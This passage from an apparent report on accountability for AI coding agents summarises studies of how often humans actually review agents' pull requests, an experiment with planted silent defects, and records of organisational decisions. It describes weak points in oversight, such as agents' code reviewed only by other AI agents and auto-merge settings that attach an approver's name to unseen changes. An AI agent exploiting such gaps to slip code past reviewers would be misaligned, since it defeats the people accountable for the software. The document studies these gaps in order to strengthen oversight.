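GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate AI output before using it, but Farrag and Saber found no document describing a record that the user had done so. This finding deserves some caution, because other readers had refuted five of the eight claims of absence in an earlier version of the study. Organisations use GitHub's audit log to investigate events on their accounts. The log's documented fields for a submitted review do not include whether the reviewer approved the change or what they assessed, although the pull request itself does show approvals, as Manji's data did. GitHub keeps the log entries for 180 days, so somebody investigating a seal failure seven months after the review would not find them.

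### What review histories show

Several studies have measured how often people visibly review the work of coding agents. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub repositories. They then compared pull requests by agents and humans within the same repositories:

| | All agent pull requests | Agent pull requests, shared repositories | Human pull requests, shared repositories |
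|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI agents | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the second and third columns, the share with a human reviewer was almost the same whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. A repository's habits seem to affect this share more than the type of author does, although the first column alone suggests that people rarely look at agents' work.

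In the shared repositories, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on humans' pull requests. A person who writes "fix this" to an agent appears in the history as a reviewer but may not have evaluated the code. Duma and colleagues class the remaining comments as human review, but these include brief remarks such as "done" and "thanks".

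Someone may have looked at a pull request even if it has no recorded review. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, though somebody might have read it and approved it silently. Under that rule, Ben's approval of r2 would probably have counted as no review if he had written nothing.

Other counts are similar. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests by agents. Of these, 79% had no visible exchange of feedback and no commit by a reviewer, and 15% had visible human participation. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) counted agents' pull requests that were merged without any outside comment or review, and found 79% in one dataset and 49% in another. Codex accounted for 90% of the unreviewed merges in the first dataset, so that figure largely describes how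 people used one tool. The figure also comes from AIDev, the collection that Duma and colleagues and Chung and Hassan used, so these results do not independently confirm each other.

Chung and Hassan found that about 90% of Copilot's pull requests entered a review phase, while 76.5% of those made with OpenAI's tools went straight to merging. But in 34 repositories where people used both kinds of tool, the difference in human approval partly reversed, which suggests that the difference came from the repositories' rules as much as from the tools. Their data also did not show whether a review was thorough or just a 30-second "looks good to me".

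At least one result points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. Reviewers may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more correction. The figure covers only changes that people discussed, so many others may have received no discussion.

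### An experiment with hidden defects

Review histories cannot show whether a reviewer would have caught a fault, because nobody knows how many faults there were. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by planting faults. Each of the 36 participants had six short Python tasks and a coding agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

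The reviewers missed 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. In 34 of those cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asked reviewers to state their confidence with each approval would therefore learn little about whether they had found the faults.

Most of the participants had made an effort, and the researchers traced how far it went:

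| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other means |

One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. The largest loss in the table came from people who ran general checks and never tried a case like that. In five other tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. A log of those five would show that the person ran a relevant test and that the revealing result was on the screen.

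More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. An engineer's qualifications are therefore useful evidence at the fourth step, but even the advanced group missed 43% of the defects.

The order of the tasks may also have affected how many defects participants caught. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is weak. If it holds up, an investigator could learn from the changes Ben reviewed just before r2, since a run of good ones might have made him less careful.

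These were short laboratory tasks, and one participant admitted to checking less because the stakes felt low. Detection ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Engineers might do better with a pump they know well, or worse with thousands of lines to check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 69% of 202 surveyed developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents, and about half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

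### Output doubled and reverts did not rise

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that frequent shallow reviews like these don't harm software quality. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the work, so each reviewer's load doubled.

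| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of pull requests approved without a comment stayed at about half. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and neither did the rate of fixes after merging. This is good evidence that the company's speed did not cause a large increase in obviously broken code.

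Reverts miss many problems, however, because a developer reverts a change only after somebody has noticed a problem, traced it to that change and decided that undoing it is the best remedy. A security hole that nobody has found produces no revert, and neither does code that works but is hard to maintain. In the pump case, a limit that was slightly too high would stand until a seal failed, possibly long after the end of a study. Farrag and Saber cite older research on three open-source projects that did find more defects after release in components whose reviews had few participants. That finding is a correlation and predates coding agents, and AI reviewers may now catch some of the faults that people used to find.

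Even if they catch all of them, the result would answer the question about quality but not the one about accountability. A forum needs somebody who can explain why a change seemed acceptable. If AI systems write and review most of a company's code, the code could stay as good as before while fewer and fewer changes have a person who can give that explanation. Pinto and colleagues saw this in their classroom, where most students said they could not explain their application's code to a colleague or modify it without the agent.

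### Can a company record attention?

One proposal is to log how long each reviewer spends on a change. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of the difference may be the time it took to repair the defect after finding it. A very short time can still show that a reviewer did not read the change. If Ben approved a 1,000-line change 20 seconds after first opening it, he did not read it. Forty minutes would be much weaker evidence that he did, because he might have been away from his desk. The time between a request and its approval is weaker evidence still, since most of it is waiting.

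More elaborate measurements did not help much. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and watches that recorded their heart rates. Some eye movements differed between tasks they resolved and tasks they missed, but the differences mostly vanished or reversed when the researchers compared each person's own successes and failures. The heart and breathing data showed no reliable difference. Participants spent about 62% of the time not typing on tasks they resolved, compared with 43% on tasks they missed, so a company that rewarded visible activity would be rewarding the wrong behavior.

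Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better than asking how confident they were. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they caught. The ratings were informative only when compared with each person's usual answer, so Ben's "4" could not be compared with Ana's. The ratings also had no consequences, whereas Ben would have a reason to give a high rating if a low one could delay a release or count against him in an investigation.

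People who are required to keep a record may leave it incomplete or falsify it, as some students did in the course that Pinto and colleagues studied. Students had to write a dated specification before each piece of code, save every conversation with their agents and deliver at least 100,000 lines. Three of the 18 teams saved no conversations, and only 48% of the agents' commits fell within two hours of a recorded conversation. The specifications were supposed to keep the students in control, but agents wrote 69% of them. All three teams that reached 100,000 lines did so with generated code that their applications never used. One team rewrote its Git history to backdate its specifications, which the researchers discovered from GitHub's separate log of repository activity.

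The students had one week and a grade at stake, and professional engineers may behave differently. But a company should expect the same failures if it demands proof of review from people who lack the time to review. A requirement can also produce a true but unhelpful record. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (Parreira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) covers a university course that required students to disclose their use of AI. In the 2025 class, 66% of active project repositories named AI tools, but only 42% stated what any tool had contributed.

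Written reasons have the same weakness. A reviewer can write "checked, looks good" every time or have an AI agent write something longer. None of these studies tested whether requiring reasons makes reviewers more careful. The most useful reasons make a claim that somebody can check later, such as Ben's "seal rated to 8 bar". A company could require such a reason only for changes that are dangerous or hard to undo, so that reviewers don't learn to fill in the box automatically.

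A company could also use the experiment's method and occasionally send reviewers a change with a known fault, in a test copy that can never reach a pump. The share of these faults that they catch would show how well its reviews work in general, and so whether the company can usually rely on a record such as "approved by Ben". It would not prove that Ben paid attention to r2.

### Could the reviewer refuse?

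An approval is weak evidence of a person's judgement if the change would have gone ahead without it. The company can fairly easily record whether approval was formally required by keeping the rule that blocked the merge without Ben's approval, along with any exceptions to it. Exceptions matter because Farrag and Saber found that users could turn on or off, or might be allowed to bypass, 13 of the 15 compulsory checks they examined.

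Practical freedom is harder to document. If Ben has rejected changes before and the company respected his decisions, that is good evidence he could have rejected r2. If he has approved 400 changes in a row, they may all have been sound, or he may have learned that refusing caused trouble. Emails about deadlines and interviews with his colleagues would help show which. The company that He and colleagues studied measured its success by merged pull requests per engineer, and management wanted to double that figure. A reviewer who rejected a colleague's change would have lowered it. The study does not show that reviewers felt this pressure, but an investigator would want to ask whether they did.

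Too little time also limits a person's freedom to refuse. Someone who may reject any change but has two minutes for each can reject only the ones that look wrong at a glance.

### The moral crumple zone

When a record names one person at the end of a long process, people may be tempted to blame that person for a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

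Approval records can create this position even when every entry is correct. Suppose the pump company doubles its output with coding agents and keeps the same two reviewers. Ben's name is on every approval, with the time and the exact revision. After an accident, investigators can most easily use the record to find who approved the change. The record may not include the decisions, made in meetings, that left him a few minutes for each approval. A more precise record of his approvals would therefore make him look more responsible without giving him more control.

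Farrag and Saber give an example of how software settings can separate a person's approval from the merge that follows. A developer can set GitHub to merge a pull request automatically once it has the required approvals and checks, which may happen after the approver has moved on to other work. GitHub turns the setting off if new changes come from someone without write access, but leaves it on if they come from someone with write access, which can include an agent. Unless the company has turned on GitHub's further protections, the approver's name may then appear beside code the approver never saw.

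They acknowledge that the terms of service divide responsibility between the provider and the user, and that the user is usually an organisation, so the terms do not by themselves single out an employee. The idea of a crumple zone also should not excuse everyone who approves bad work. If Ben had a quiet afternoon, knew the seal well and had rejected changes before, he had real control and may not have used it. The five steps help tell these situations apart, but only if the record includes his workload and his options as well as his signature.

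### Recording the organisation's decisions

One way to address the crumple zone is to record more of the decisions that came before the last one. In *Decision Provenance* (2019), Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval proposed using provenance to expose the whole chain behind a system's behaviour, including the decisions people made while designing it. The term "decision provenance" is also used more narrowly, for AI outputs that change a scientific workflow. In a related paper, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Singh argued that records should cover both the organisational and technical parts of an automated system, starting with the decision to commission it, so that outsiders can review the process and not just a single output.

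For the pump company, such a record would include the choice of coding agent, the tests the company ran before adopting it, the number of reviewers, the targets it set and any warnings from staff. PROV can already represent these. Ben's review followed version 3 of the review policy, which is an entity with a history of its own. If Carla, the head of engineering, set that policy after reading a report on reviewers' workloads, the record could add:

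```
activity(settingPolicy)
used(settingPolicy, workloadReport)
wasGeneratedBy(reviewPolicy, settingPolicy)
wasAssociatedWith(settingPolicy, Carla, -, [prov:role="policy owner"])
```

An investigator could now follow the links from Ben's approval to the policy, and from there to Carla and the report. If the report warned that each reviewer was handling 40 changes a day, the company would have to explain why it kept the policy. Ben would still have to explain his own review.

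Recording these decisions is harder than recording commits. Git and GitHub produce a history as people work, but somebody has to write down why a company bought a tool or declined to hire a third reviewer. The people best placed to do so are often the ones the record would expose. A record can also recreate Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. If it lists 20 people who each had a small part in the outcome, each of them can blame the other 19, so the company should name one person to answer for each decision when it makes that decision.

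The forum also has to be able to see the record. A company's own safety committee can demand the workload report, but a customer may have no right to it unless the contract grants one. Without that right, the customer would see only what the company chose to show, which might be little more than Ben's approval.
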